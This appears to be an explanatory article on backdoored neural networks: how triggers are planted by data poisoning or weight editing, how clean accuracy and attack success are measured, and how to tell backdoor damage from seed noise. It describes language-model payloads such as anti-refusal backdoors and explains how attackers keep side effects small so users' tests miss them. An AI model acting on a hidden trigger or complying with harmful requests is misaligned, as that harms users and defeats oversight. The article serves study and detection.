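# Side effects of planting a backdoor in a neural network: damage to utility and behavior, and whether it gives the backdoor away

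## Backdoors, clean accuracy and what counts as a side effect

A backdoor, also called a trojan, is a behavior that someone plants in a machine-learning model and that appears when the input contains a chosen trigger. The trigger may be a sticker in a photograph, a rare word, a phrase or a whole topic. The payload is what the attacker wants the model to do in response, such as misread a road sign or comply with a request it would normally refuse. On clean inputs, which lack the trigger, the model is meant to behave as it would without the backdoor. This is demanding because the backdoor and the model's ordinary abilities share the same weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts, so changing them to plant the backdoor may also change other behavior.

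### How an attacker plants a backdoor

The classic image example is a traffic-sign detector. In *BadNets* (2017), Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg started with 8,612 images of US signs in three classes, stop, speed-limit and warning. They copied some of the stop-sign images, digitally added a small sticker to each copy, changed its label to "speed limit", and trained the network on the originals and altered copies together. To match the changed labels, the network had to learn to look for the sticker. They then put a real yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. In this attack, stop is called the source class and speed-limit is called the target class.

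Much the same recipe works on text. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, fine-tuned small language models (trained them a little further) to answer simple questions correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. In a fraction of the training examples, Khilar put the phrase "Quartz ledger:" before the question and changed the desired reply to agree with the user. If a user guesses that the capital of Peru is Quito, the model should answer Lima, unless the question begins with "Quartz ledger:", when it should agree that the capital is Quito.

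Both examples are data poisoning, in which the attacker alters training examples and lets ordinary training do the work. In their survey, *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021), Guo, Tondi and Barni write the result as a single minimization over the weights $\theta$:

$$\theta_\alpha=\arg\min_\theta\Big(\sum_{\text{clean}}L\big(f_\theta(x_i),y_i\big)+\sum_{\text{poisoned}}L\big(f_\theta(\tilde x_i),\tilde y_i\big)\Big)$$

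Here $L$ is the training loss, $f_\theta$ is the model, and $\tilde x_i$ and $\tilde y_i$ are a triggered input and the label the attacker wants for it. One set of weights has to serve both sums. The subscript $\alpha$ is the poison rate, the share of training examples that the attacker has altered. (Sources differ on the denominator. If an attacker adds 1,000 poisoned images to 50,000 clean ones, the rate is 2% of the clean set but 1.96% of the whole.)

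The clean examples keep the model useful, and they can also help plant the backdoor. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that a small set of poisoned examples can fail to plant a backdoor on its own but does so reliably when mixed with clean examples in the same format. Poisoned examples alone leave it unclear which feature of the input the odd behavior is tied to, and adding the clean ones makes it clear that the feature is the trigger.

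An attacker who controls the training, such as someone who offers training as a service, can also pick the learning rate or write a loss function designed to make the backdoor easier to install. Another option is to skip training and edit the weights directly. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research program on the subject, describes a method called BadEdit that treats one block inside a language model as a lookup table. The attacker records the internal pattern that the trigger produces (the key), searches for a block output that makes the model produce the payload (the value), and uses a formula to rewrite the block's weights so that this key returns this value. Fifteen clean samples and their poisoned counterparts were enough, and the success rate was often near-perfect.

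### Two scores that can hide a change

Researchers usually evaluate a backdoor with two metrics. Clean accuracy is the share of clean test inputs that the model classifies correctly. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs on which the payload appears. Guo and colleagues exclude inputs that already belong to the target class, because a model without a backdoor should also assign them to that class. An attacker wants clean accuracy equal to that of a model without a backdoor and an ASR near 100%.

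Suppose a test set has 500 stop signs, 300 warning signs and 200 speed-limit signs. A model without a backdoor classifies 450, 270 and 180 of them correctly, or 900 of 1,000. A backdoored model classifies 460, 280 and 160 correctly, which is also 900, and misreads 98% of stickered stop signs as the attacker intended. Clean accuracy is unchanged and the ASR is high, but accuracy on plain speed-limit signs has fallen from 90% to 80%.

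In the traffic-sign experiment, the backdoor triggered by a flower sticker had an attack success rate of 93.7%. Average clean accuracy rose from 90.0% to 90.2%, but accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 84.7%. Gu and colleagues trained one model per trigger for this attack, so the flower result alone can't show how much of the drop is due to the backdoor and how much to chance.

Accuracy broken down by class can still miss changes, because a model may get some images in a class newly wrong and others newly right. In *How to Inject Backdoors with Better Consistency*, Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2021) took a clean classifier of small photographs and trained it further on poisoned data, reaching an ASR of 99.35%. Accuracy barely changed, from 94.72% to 94.79%, but the correlation between which photographs each model got right was 0.739, where 1 would mean complete agreement.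 Any further training, poisoned or not, would presumably cause some of this disagreement.

For language models, "clean accuracy" sometimes measures very little. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted a backdoor that switches a model's output from English to German. They defined clean accuracy as the share of untriggered outputs in which the model does not switch. This checks only the false-trigger rate, the share of clean inputs on which the payload appears anyway, so a model whose English had become worse could still score 100%.

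### What counts as a side effect

Let $f_b$ be the backdoored model, $f_c$ the model the same training would have produced without the attacker's interference, and $T$ the set of triggered inputs on which the attacker wants the payload. A side effect is any difference between $f_b$ and $f_c$ caused by planting the backdoor, other than the payload on $T$. Nobody can observe $f_c$ exactly, so researchers approximate it with a matched clean control, which is a model trained the same way on the same data minus the poisoned examples.

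This definition is broader than the everyday sense of "side effect". It includes improvements, since a backdoored model may be better at something, and unintended effects of the trigger as well as changes on clean inputs. It doesn't cover what the trigger does to an honest model. In the traffic-sign study, for example, stickers alone lowered the honest network's average accuracy from 90.0% to 82.0%.

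Some attackers want the model to get worse, so whether a drop in performance counts as a side effect can depend on the attacker's goal, and test scores alone do not settle it. In one variant of their attack, Gu and colleagues gave stickered signs random wrong labels. The resulting network read only 1.3% of stickered signs correctly, compared with 82.0% for the network without the backdoor. That drop was the payload. The possible side effect was a much smaller drop in average accuracy on clean signs, from 90.0% to 86.4%. Some attacks on language models also aim to reduce the model's ability. In their main experiment, Souly and colleagues used 250 poisoned documents to make models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters write gibberish after a trigger. He, Jiang and colleagues, in *Watch Out for Your Guidance on Generation!*, planted backdoors that lower the quality of a model's reasoning or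 writing when the user asks for a certain kind of answer, such as a short one.

Damage from removing a backdoor is also separate from damage caused by planting it. Defenders often retrain or prune a suspect model to remove a possible backdoor, and Reese and colleagues write that this always lowers clean accuracy somewhat, even when the model had no backdoor. Accuracy lost after such a cleanup is therefore weak evidence of what planting the backdoor did.

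Finally, an attacker can poison data without any trigger, simply to make a model perform worse. Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, tested both this kind of attack and backdoors under one protocol, on simple classifiers rather than neural networks. They altered 20% of the training examples for a logistic-regression model of handwritten digits and tested it on 2,000 images. Random wrong labels cut its accuracy from 90.05% to 83.00%, while a backdoor (a white square in the corner, always labeled "0") left it at 89.80%, with an ASR of 98.84%. At the same poison rate, a backdoor did more damage to a linear support vector machine, another simple classifier, which lost 3.3 points on pictures of clothing. That loss may be a side effect of the backdoor, but the 7 points lost to wrong labels are not, because that attack planted no backdoor.

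### Four kinds of side effect

Finding a side effect depends mostly on whether it appears on clean or triggered inputs and whether it affects the attacked task or another one. These two distinctions give four cases, which might look like this for a detector with a stop-sign backdoor.

| | Attacked task | Another task |
|---|---|---|
| **Clean input** | Plain speed-limit signs are harder for the model to read | After retraining on vehicles, the model is worse at plain photographs of trucks |
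| **Triggered input** | The sticker also changes how the model reads warning signs | After retraining on vehicles, the sticker makes every vehicle a "bus" |

A measured example of the first cell, clean input and attacked task, is the fall in speed-limit accuracy under the flower trigger.

A backdoor can have side effects on triggered inputs within the attacked task, as Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2019) show in *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set*. They added a faint pattern to 1,000 photographs of automobiles, labeled them "truck", and trained 25 classifiers for each of two patterns. Clean accuracy averaged 0.912 or 0.913, against 0.915 for classifiers trained on clean data, and the ASR was above 0.97. Although the attack targeted only automobiles, many of the classifiers also labeled large shares of some of the other eight non-truck classes "truck"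 when the pattern was added. Xiang and colleagues call this "collateral damage" and attribute it to some classes resembling the source class. Attackers often want triggered inputs from every class to be given the target label, and in such an attack the same result would be the intended effect.

On clean inputs, a backdoored model can improve on the attacked task while getting worse at others. *Backdoor Attacks for In-Context Learning with Language Models* (2023) planted backdoors in three language models by fine-tuning them on text-classification tasks. Clean accuracy on the attacked task mostly rose, because the fine-tuning data included clean examples of that task. Performance fell on some unrelated tasks, though most models kept at least 75% of the original model's performance. Because the comparison is with the original model, not with one fine-tuned on the clean examples alone, ordinary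 fine-tuning may account for part of the loss. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) trained about 800 backdoored language models and matched clean controls. They found little loss on clean tasks in general, but some backdoored models showed large deviations on truthfulness benchmarks, which none of the backdoors targeted.

The oddest results are in the last cell, where the input contains the trigger but the model is performing another task. In *The Ripple Effect*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2025) planted a backdoor in a language model so that the word "Trump" made it classify film reviews as negative. They then adapted the model to sort encyclopedia entries into 14 categories, and it put 99.88% of the entries containing the trigger under "Animal". They call this kind of side effect a backdoor complication.

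### Why side effects matter

Side effects on clean inputs harm users even if the attacker never uses the backdoor. A driver whose car misreads plain speed-limit signs is worse off even if no one ever puts a trigger sticker on a stop sign. Many users also adapt models made by someone else, so a fault on a task the attacker never considered can still affect them.

Side effects put all of an attacker's work at risk, because a user who notices them may reject the network. Gu and colleagues model the user as someone who tests the delivered network on private data and rejects it if accuracy falls below a threshold. The attacker does not see that data, so cannot be sure which losses the user will notice. Changes on triggered inputs can be just as risky when the trigger is an ordinary object. Xiang and colleagues point out that if the trigger is a pair of glasses, someone may put on glasses innocently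 and see the classifier's output change.

Defenders want to find side effects, because those on clean inputs are visible without the trigger. They usually do not know the trigger, and trying every phrase is hopeless. The model in most of Khilar's experiments has a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens (words or pieces of words), and a trigger can be several tokens long. Side effects can also surface during a failed search for the trigger. Hughes and colleagues tried three search methods that follow the model's gradients, and none recovered a planted trigger. The searches instead found generic strings that jailbreak the model, meaning that they get it past its refusals. Hughes and colleagues argue that such broad vulnerability is itself suspicious.

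Faults are hard to interpret because models without backdoors have them too. Reese and colleagues report that false alarms were a major problem throughout their program, often because a detector had flagged ordinary misclassification. A network that keeps misclassifying one kind of sign may have a backdoor or may just have been trained badly.

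## Telling damage done by a backdoor from ordinary variation between models

Comparing a backdoored model with the model the attacker started from is a misleading way to find out what the backdoor changed. The attacker also trained the model further, and further training changes a model's behavior even when the data is harmless.

*Neural Network Surgery* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2021) gives an example without a backdoor. The researchers took a chatbot trained on film dialogue, which used offensive words in 2.2% of its replies, and tuned it on fresh dialogue until it used none. Human judges found the new replies about as fluent as the old ones (3.57 on average, against 3.51 before). But when the researchers scored each reply by its overlap with a reference reply, the scores before and after tuning had a correlation of only 0.312, so how well the chatbot handled a given prompt before tuning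 was a poor guide to how well it handled that prompt afterwards.

If the clean model used for comparison is trained from scratch, its accuracy may differ from the backdoored model's by chance. Training starts from random weights and takes the examples in random order, both set by a number called the seed. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained the same image classifier 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs with 10,000 test images, changing only the seed. Accuracy averaged 94.42% with a standard deviation of 0.15 points, and the best and worst runs were 1.4 points apart. *Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* (2021) tested 500 seeds on the same photographs and found that accuracies around 90.5% were as common as accuracies around 91.0%. A half-point drop after poisoning could easily be due to the seed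 rather than the backdoor.

Giving the clean and backdoored models the same seed doesn't remove the ordinary variation between them. Jordan confirmed an earlier finding that changing a single bit in the starting weights can make two runs disagree as much as a new seed does. Adding poisoned examples disturbs training far more than changing one bit. The hardware also adds some randomness. Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues (2021), in *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions*, measured churn, the share of test inputs on which two models give different answers. Networks trained on graphics processors with identical starting weights and data order still disagreed on 3.7% of images.

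### The matched clean control

Comparing a group of backdoored models with a group of clean controls isolates the effect of the backdoor, provided both groups use the same starting model, number of passes through the data and learning rate. Each group needs several seeds so that the researcher can compare the gap between the groups with the spread within them.

ToxScreen, the benchmark of about 800 backdoored language models by Hughes and colleagues, uses matched controls on a large scale. It starts from six openly available chat models with between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters, and the attacks have four objectives:

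- **Anti-refusal:** the model complies with harmful requests when the trigger is present.
- **Misclassification:** the model labels harmful prompts "safe".
- **Sentiment steering:** the model's answers turn strongly negative.
- **Entity steering:** the model is negative about one named person (Elon Musk) whenever a prompt concerns him, so the topic itself is the trigger.

For the first three objectives, the trigger is the single token "pls", a phrase giving the year as 2027, a set of names for Joe Biden, or a prompt rewritten in Gen-Z slang, depending on the model. The poison rate is 10% of the full mixture for most models and 1% or 5% for the rest.

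The training mixture has three parts. For an anti-refusal backdoor, the poisoned part pairs harmful requests containing the trigger with compliant answers. The "clean-paired" part pairs harmful requests that lack the trigger with refusals. The third part is ordinary instructions with ordinary answers, meant to preserve general ability. For every configuration, Hughes and colleagues also fine-tuned a control on the second and third parts alone. The backdoored model and the control were trained on the same refusals and ordinary answers, so these can't explain a difference between them.

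The control isn't a perfect match for the backdoored model. A mixture with 500 clean-paired and 500 ordinary examples needs about 111 poisoned ones to reach a 10% poison rate, so the control trains on about 111 fewer examples per pass. A more serious problem is that Hughes and colleagues report no repeated seeds. They found that scores on most benchmarks moved by a few points in either direction and called this consistent with fine-tuning noise, which is plausible, but they did not measure the noise. Testing many models partly makes up for this. If each backdoored model has its own control, chance should raise some scores and lower others, so a shift in the same direction across many pairs is evidence of a real effect, even when the difference in any single pair is not.

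### How large a difference has to be

Suppose a backdoored model and its control each take a test of $n$ questions, drawn separately, and both have a true accuracy of $p$. Their scores will differ by chance, and 95% of the time the gap will be smaller than about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{n}}$$

When two models are each tested on 100 questions and score around 80%, their accuracies must differ by about 11 points before sampling error becomes an unlikely explanation. With 10,000 images and 93% accuracy, the threshold is 0.7 points, but for a single class of 1,000 images it is 2.2 points, so damage to one class is harder to establish than damage overall. Hughes and colleagues measured attack success on 100 prompts from each source, so the 11-point threshold also applies to their rates near 80%.

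A backdoor can do more damage than these thresholds and still go undetected. If it lowers accuracy by 11 points, the measured gap will exceed 11 points only about half the time. The true loss has to be about 16 points for a 100-question test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Lowering the threshold to one point takes about 12,300 questions at 80% accuracy.

Giving both models the same questions helps, because questions that both get right or both get wrong cancel out, leaving only those that exactly one model gets right. If $d$ is the share of such questions, the threshold becomes roughly $1.96\sqrt{d/n}$.

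Say the control gets 80 of 100 questions right and the backdoored model gets 70. As two independent tests, this 10-point gap is not significant, since the threshold at these scores is about 12 points. Now go question by question:

- If exactly one model is right on 14 questions, the control must have won 12 of them and the backdoored model 2. Fair coin flips would give a split at least that uneven only 1.3% of the time, so the gap is probably real.
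- If exactly one model is right on 30 questions, the split is 20 to 10. Coin flips would do that about 10% of the time, and the result stays inconclusive.

This is McNemar's test. Anyone who saved the individual answers can run it without testing the models again, but the two accuracy figures alone aren't enough.

Pairing lowers the threshold on CIFAR-10 from 0.66 points to 0.43, based on figures from Bhojanapalli and colleagues. Their clean networks were about 94% accurate, and any two of them gave different answers on 5.7% of images. Their breakdown implies that exactly one of the two was right on about 4.9%. Jordan's 60,000 runs give nearly the same number, since two runs drawn from a distribution with a standard deviation of 0.15 points will differ by less than 0.42 points 95% of the time.

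Pairing helps less in some settings. *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning* (2026) reports that changing which examples were in the test set shifted one churn rate by 5.6 points. Paired differences between training methods varied less, but one still shifted by 3.9 points.

Adding test questions also can't remove real differences between seeds. On CIFAR-10 these differences are tiny. Jordan split the test images into two halves and found that the best quarter of runs on the first half were only 0.02 points better than average on the second, so nearly all of their advantage was luck with particular images. He estimated that accuracy on an unlimited supply of similar photographs would vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.033 points.

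Fine-tuned language models can be much less stable. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT, an early language model, 1,000 times each on a small language task. The smaller model's test error had a standard deviation of 0.80 points between runs, little of which reflected real differences in quality. The larger model's was 2.24 points, and almost all of it reflected real differences. Two clean copies of the larger model could therefore be 6 points apart, and testing them on more examples would only confirm the difference. With five seeds in each group, the group averages must differ by about 3 points to be statistically significant, and with ten seeds by about 2. These figures are rough because a few runs failed badly and the errors aren't normally distributed. Jordan also found larger real differences between seeds when the test images were unlike the training images, so confirming a side effect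 that appears only on unusual inputs takes more seeds.

Large benchmarks also produce false positives. A researcher who ran four tests on each of 800 backdoored models would make 3,200 comparisons. About 160 of them would cross a 95% threshold by chance even if no backdoor had any effect.

### Equal accuracy, different answers

Two models without backdoors can be equally accurate and still disagree on individual inputs. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (2024) describes this in lending data, where accuracy was nearly uniform across seeds but an applicant's result could depend on the seed. Companies also worry about such changes in predictions, called churn, because they can disrupt systems built around the earlier model without improving accuracy, as *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) notes.

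For backdoors, Zhang, Ren and colleagues call such changes "instance-wise side effects", and they measure them with a consistency score. Let $s_i$ be the clean model's score on clean input $i$ (1 if right and 0 if wrong, for a classifier) and $s'_i$ the backdoored model's score on the same input. Consistency is the correlation between the two:

$$C=\frac{\sum_i (s_i-\bar s)(s'_i-\bar s')}{\sqrt{\sum_i (s_i-\bar s)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (s'_i-\bar s')^2}}$$

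When Zhang and colleagues backdoored a classifier of film reviews, accuracy fell from 93.59% to 93.26%, but consistency with the original model was only 0.697. Churn also counts cases where both models are wrong in different ways, which consistency ignores. Neither measure detects a change in confidence that leaves the answer the same, so researchers compare the full output probabilities to find such changes.

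The consistency of 0.697 is measured against the initial model, so it includes changes that harmless tuning would also have caused. Judging the damage from the backdoor requires a baseline, the consistency between two clean models. The churn figures above imply that this is about 0.57 for two CIFAR-10 networks trained with different seeds. In the work on "better consistency", Zhang and colleagues trained a backdoored CIFAR-10 network from scratch. Its accuracy was 94.74%, against 94.72% for the clean network, and the consistency between the two was 0.547. The baseline comes from a different kind of network, so the small gap between 0.547 and 0.57 means little. Changing the seed alone would have caused most of the disagreement.

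Their other backdoored network, which they made by tuning the clean one, scored higher, at 0.739. Much of the difference is probably due to the shared starting point rather than a less damaging backdoor. The right baseline for this network would be the clean network tuned for just as long on clean data alone.

### How "not significant" turns into "no side effect"

With few runs and a small test set, even real damage will often not be statistically significant. Papers on backdoor attacks sometimes report the lack of a significant difference as proof that the model is unharmed.

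Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation*, studied a service that compresses a large set of images into a tiny synthetic one, such as 50,000 photographs into 100 images. A malicious provider hides a backdoor in the synthetic images, and any model the customer trains on them inherits it. The researchers tested 16 combinations of compression method, network and dataset, with ten runs each. In one combination, which used photographs of house numbers, the clean models were 6.75% less accurate in relative terms than the backdoored ones. A Welch t-test, which compares two averages without assuming equal spread, gave a p-value of 0.894. If there were no true difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large 89% of the time. Liu and colleagues attributed the gap to fluctuation and concluded that all their backdoored models were as useful as clean ones.

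The test can't support that conclusion. It covers one combination out of 16, and a high p-value means that the data are compatible with no difference, but they are also compatible with some real differences. With ten runs per group, a gap has to reach about 0.94 standard deviations to be statistically significant in such a test.

On a harder dataset with 100 classes, Liu and colleagues again reported no significant loss. In one setting, clean accuracy was 38.5% for clean models (standard deviation 0.9 points) and 37.3% for models with the stronger of the two backdoors (standard deviation 1.1 points). If these figures also come from ten runs each, as the paper's general setup states, the same Welch test gives a p-value of about 0.02, so the drop is significant by the usual standard.

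*Neural Network Surgery* makes the same mistake in its scoring. It marks a backdoored model's clean accuracy as satisfactory if a t-test over three runs finds no significant difference from the initial model. With three runs, the gap must exceed two standard deviations to count as significant, so an attack can look harmless just because the researchers ran it so few times.

To show that a backdoor does little harm, a researcher has to choose a tolerable loss in advance, say one point, and then check that the whole confidence interval for the loss lies below it. In the 100-class example, the 95% interval runs from about 0.3 to 2.1 points, so the data rule out a loss of 5 points but not a loss of 2.

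## Why planting a backdoor can change behavior on clean inputs

In principle, a backdoor should do little harm to a model's ordinary behavior. Triggers are rare in clean data, so a network can learn to react to one without changing its other answers, and large networks have spare capacity. A fixed trigger such as a sticker is also much easier to recognize than a dog or a road sign. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021) treats training on poisoned data as learning two tasks at once, and reports that the backdoor task is much easier. Poisoned examples therefore reach a low loss early in training, and the paper's proposed defense uses this to pick them out, then trains the model to forget them. The resulting models were almost as accurate on clean inputs as models trained on clean data.

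### Orthogonality and linearity

*Exploring the Orthogonality and Linearity of Backdoor Attacks* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) measured how separate the backdoor task is from the clean task. Image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 under a range of attacks learned the backdoor first. With a simple patch as the trigger, the attack success rate was 100% after 10 passes through the data, when clean accuracy was 71%. The backdoor also remained after 10 passes of training on poisoned data followed by 100 on clean data alone.

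Orthogonality is about the direction in which each task pushes the weights. Zhang and colleagues computed the average gradient $g_c$ over a batch of clean images and the average gradient $g_b$ over a batch of triggered ones, and took the angle between them:

$$\text{angle}=\arccos\frac{g_b\cdot g_c}{\lVert g_b\rVert\,\lVert g_c\rVert}$$

When the two tasks' gradients are at 90°, a small training step for one task leaves the average loss on the other unchanged. The patch attack scored 79° at the end of training, and most other attacks scored between 61° and 75°. The exception was a "composite" attack, whose trigger combines ordinary image features. It scored 43°, about the same as a network without a backdoor (42°). Zhang and colleagues treat roughly 70° as orthogonal in practice, but the cosine of 70° is 0.34, so a step along one gradient still moves about a third of its length in the direction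 of the other.

Linearity describes how simple the trigger detector is. Zhang and colleagues picked out the 3% of neurons that contributed most on poisoned images, added random noise to the inputs of this small sub-network, and checked how well a linear regression predicted the changes in its output. On a scale where 1 is a perfect fit, the patch attack scored 0.99, the composite attack 0.68 and the clean network 0.47. Their explanation is that a trigger drives these neurons to high values, where the usual activation function, ReLU, behaves like a straight line because it passes positive inputs through and turns only negative ones into zero. A single flat boundary can then separate triggered inputs from clean ones.

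None of this shows that clean inputs are safe. The theorem in the paper is about whether the backdoor survives: if the weight changes made while learning the clean task are orthogonal to the backdoor's gradient, the output on triggered inputs stays the same. Harmlessness needs the reverse. If planting the backdoor changes the weights by $\Delta$, the output on a clean input $x$ changes by approximately

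$$f_{\theta+\Delta}(x)-f_\theta(x)\approx\nabla_\theta f_\theta(x)\cdot\Delta$$

and this has to be near zero for each clean input, not just on average. An average gradient over a mixed batch can be orthogonal to the backdoor's while the gradients for one class are not.

The angle also predicts the loss of accuracy poorly. The clean network was 93.76% accurate. The composite attack lowered accuracy by 1.3 points, but an attack with a different trigger for each image lowered it by 3.3 points, even though its angle was fairly large at 71°. When Zhang and colleagues restricted the patch backdoor to a single source class, the angle fell to between 47° and 50°, yet clean accuracy stayed between 93.70% and 93.90%. Across the 13 attacks for which they report both figures, the correlation between angle and clean accuracy is only about 0.25.

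### What the theorems guarantee

The strongest guarantee comes from Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*. They prove that a single poisoned example can be enough. The attacker picks a random direction $u$, adds the training example $r u$ with the desired label, and later triggers the backdoor by adding a multiple of the same vector to an input. The attacker doesn't need to see any training data, but must know the number of examples $n$, a limit $R$ on their length, the model's architecture and output range, and the training algorithm. For a linear classifier, the poison has to be longer than

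$$\tfrac12\Big(n\tau R+\sqrt{n^2\tau^2R^2+4/C}\Big)$$

where $C$ is the weight that training puts on errors and $\tau$ is a limit on the cosine between $u$ and any clean example.

If clean inputs have no component along the direction $u$ (for example, a pixel that is always black), then $\tau=0$ and the poison does no harm to an optimally trained linear model. The learned weights split into a clean part and a multiple of $u$. Since $u\cdot x=0$ for every clean input $x$, the multiple of $u$ never affects a clean prediction. The training objective splits in the same way, so the clean part is exactly what the model would have learned without the poison. Peinemann and colleagues checked this by adding a feature that was zero in all the clean data. On 100 test samples, the predictions of the clean and poisoned models agreed to two decimal places.

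For ordinary data the guarantee is much weaker:

$$\text{risk}_{\text{clean}}(f)\le\frac{1}{1-1/n}\,\text{risk}_{\text{poisoned}}(f)$$

Here $f$ is the poisoned model, and risk is its expected distance from the best possible predictor. The left side measures risk on clean data, and the right side measures it on the poisoned mixture. With 1,000 examples the factor is 1.001. The inequality is close to a statement about averages, because clean data makes up all but $1/n$ of the mixture, so a model that does well on the mixture must also do well on clean data. It doesn't compare the poisoned model with one trained without the poison, so it would still hold if the poison ruined training and made both sides large. The result also assumes that training examples are random draws from the mixture, in which case about 37% of training sets would contain no poison.

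The attack result for neural networks further assumes that the network has ReLU activations, no bias terms and very wide layers, that its weights stay close to their random starting values, and that the attacker knows how quickly the network's output can change near the poison. There is no exact-equivalence result for networks. In experiments on seven datasets, Peinemann and colleagues found no significant increase in error overall but a "modest drop" in performance in some cases.

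Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization Bound and New Algorithm for Clean-Label Backdoor Attack*, cover attacks that leave every label correct. The attacker adds the trigger only to examples that already belong to the target class. If $\alpha$ is the share of that class the attacker alters, then with high probability

$$E_{\text{clean}}\le\frac{4-2\alpha}{1-\alpha}\,E_{\text{train}}+O\!\left(\frac{WD}{1-\alpha}\sqrt{\frac{m}{N}}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{(1-\alpha)N}}\right)$$

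where $E_{\text{clean}}$ is the error rate on new clean inputs, $E_{\text{train}}$ is the error rate on the poisoned training set, $m$ is the number of classes, $W$ and $D$ are the network's width and depth, $N$ is the number of training examples, and $\delta$ is a small allowed probability of failure. The proof finds a subset of the poisoned training set that looks like a random sample of clean data, and applies a standard bound to it.

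This bound shows that a network that fits a large enough poisoned dataset will also work on clean data, but it can't rule out a loss of a few points of accuracy. The first coefficient is 4 even when $\alpha=0$. For a network 512 units wide and 18 layers deep, trained on 50,000 images in ten classes, the first term in the large brackets is about 130, while an error rate can't exceed 1. Unless the unstated constant is tiny, the bound puts no useful limit on such a network's error.

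Yu and colleagues' own experiments show larger losses than a reader of the theorem might expect. On CIFAR-100, clean accuracy fell from 76% to 72% when they poisoned 0.8% of the training images. The target class is one of 100 and makes up only 1% of the test set, so at least three of those four points came from images of other classes. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 93% for the clean model and 93%, 91% and 93% at poison rates of 0.6%, 1% and 2%, which looks more like noise than an effect of the poison rate.

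### Natural features and wrong labels

In a linear model, a trigger that resembles natural features shifts the scores of clean inputs that contain those features. Poisoned examples contain the trigger direction $u$ and carry the target label, so training adds some weight $a$ along $u$ in favor of the target class. The target-class score of a clean input $x$ then changes by $a(u\cdot x)$. If the trigger is a yellow square, a clean photograph that contains one moves toward the target class, and its predicted label changes if it was already close to the boundary.

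Wrong labels cause a different kind of harm, because a stop sign with a sticker still looks mostly like a stop sign. Labeling it "speed limit" therefore also teaches the network to associate red octagons with speed limits. Ordinary stop signs in the training data weaken that association, which is how clean examples help tie the payload to the trigger, as Clarke and colleagues found. But if the trigger is faint, or the model can't represent it well, some of the wrong association remains.

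Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, calculate both effects in a simple model with two classes, each a bell-shaped cloud of points. The attacker shifts a fraction of the source class along a trigger direction and gives those points the target label. They prove that, for a trigger of fixed strength, overall clean accuracy does not change to first order as the poison rate rises from zero. Individual predictions do change, but the source class loses about as much accuracy as the target class gains.

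In the linear version of the model, suppose the clean classifier is 93.3% accurate on both classes, the attacker poisons 5% of the source class, and the trigger is unrelated to the difference between the classes.

| Trigger strength (in standard deviations of the noise) | ASR | Source class | Target class | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No poison | – | 93.3% | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| 1 | 10% | 91.7% | 94.6% | 93.1% |
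| 11.2 | 90% | 92.2% | 93.3% | 92.7% |

With the weak trigger, the classifier can't separate poisoned points from ordinary source points, so its decision boundary shifts and the backdoor barely works. With the strong trigger, it can fit most of the poisoned labels using the trigger, which harms the source class somewhat less. But clean inputs also vary a little along the trigger direction, and the classifier now responds to that variation, so overall accuracy falls further.

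The second-order result therefore offers less protection than it seems to. In the linear model, an attacker who poisons fewer examples needs a stronger trigger to keep the same success rate. When the success rate is held fixed in this way, the overall loss is roughly proportional to the poison rate, at 0.6 points for 5% poison and 0.12 points for 1%. Both losses are small, and the second would be very hard to measure. Seddik and Seddik also show that models that learn their own features, as modern networks do, need a much smaller increase in trigger strength. With a hundredth of the poison, the trigger must be about three times as strong, compared with ten times for the linear model.

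### Lost capacity and false alarms

A backdoor also uses some of the network's capacity. With ordinary poisoning, it's hard to measure how much this hurts performance, because training changes the whole network at once. *Towards Practical Deployment-Stage Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2021) avoids this problem by not retraining the victim network. The attack replaces a narrow path through the trained network, often just one channel per layer, with a tiny pre-trained trigger detector. The detector should output about 0 on clean inputs and a large value on triggered ones, and its output feeds directly into the score for the target class. The rest of the network stays the same, so the original network is an exact control, with no variation from seeds or further training.

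Qi and colleagues say accuracy fell because they removed a path from the network and because the detector sometimes fires on clean inputs.

How much accuracy the network loses when a path is removed depends mostly on its spare capacity. On CIFAR-10, the median drop in accuracy was 0.24 percentage points for VGG-16, a wide network, and 9.37 points for MobileNet-V2, a compact one designed for phones. The drop can also depend heavily on which path the attacker removes. In ResNet-101, trained on the large ImageNet photo collection, removing each of ten randomly chosen paths lowered accuracy from 77.4% to between 59.0% and 75.1%, with the same detector and an ASR of 100% each time.

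False alarms matter more when the trigger is hard to recognize. With four simple triggers, such as a patch or a blended cartoon, VGG-16's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 73.4% to between 72.1% and 72.6%. Qi and colleagues then used a photo filter as the trigger. Even a detector three channels wide could not reliably tell filtered photographs from ordinary ones, so they had to choose how readily it should fire:

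| Setting | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | – | 73.4% |
| Least sensitive | 18.0% | 70.2% |
| Intermediate | 67.8% | 67.7% |
| Most sensitive | 92.4% | 63.0% |

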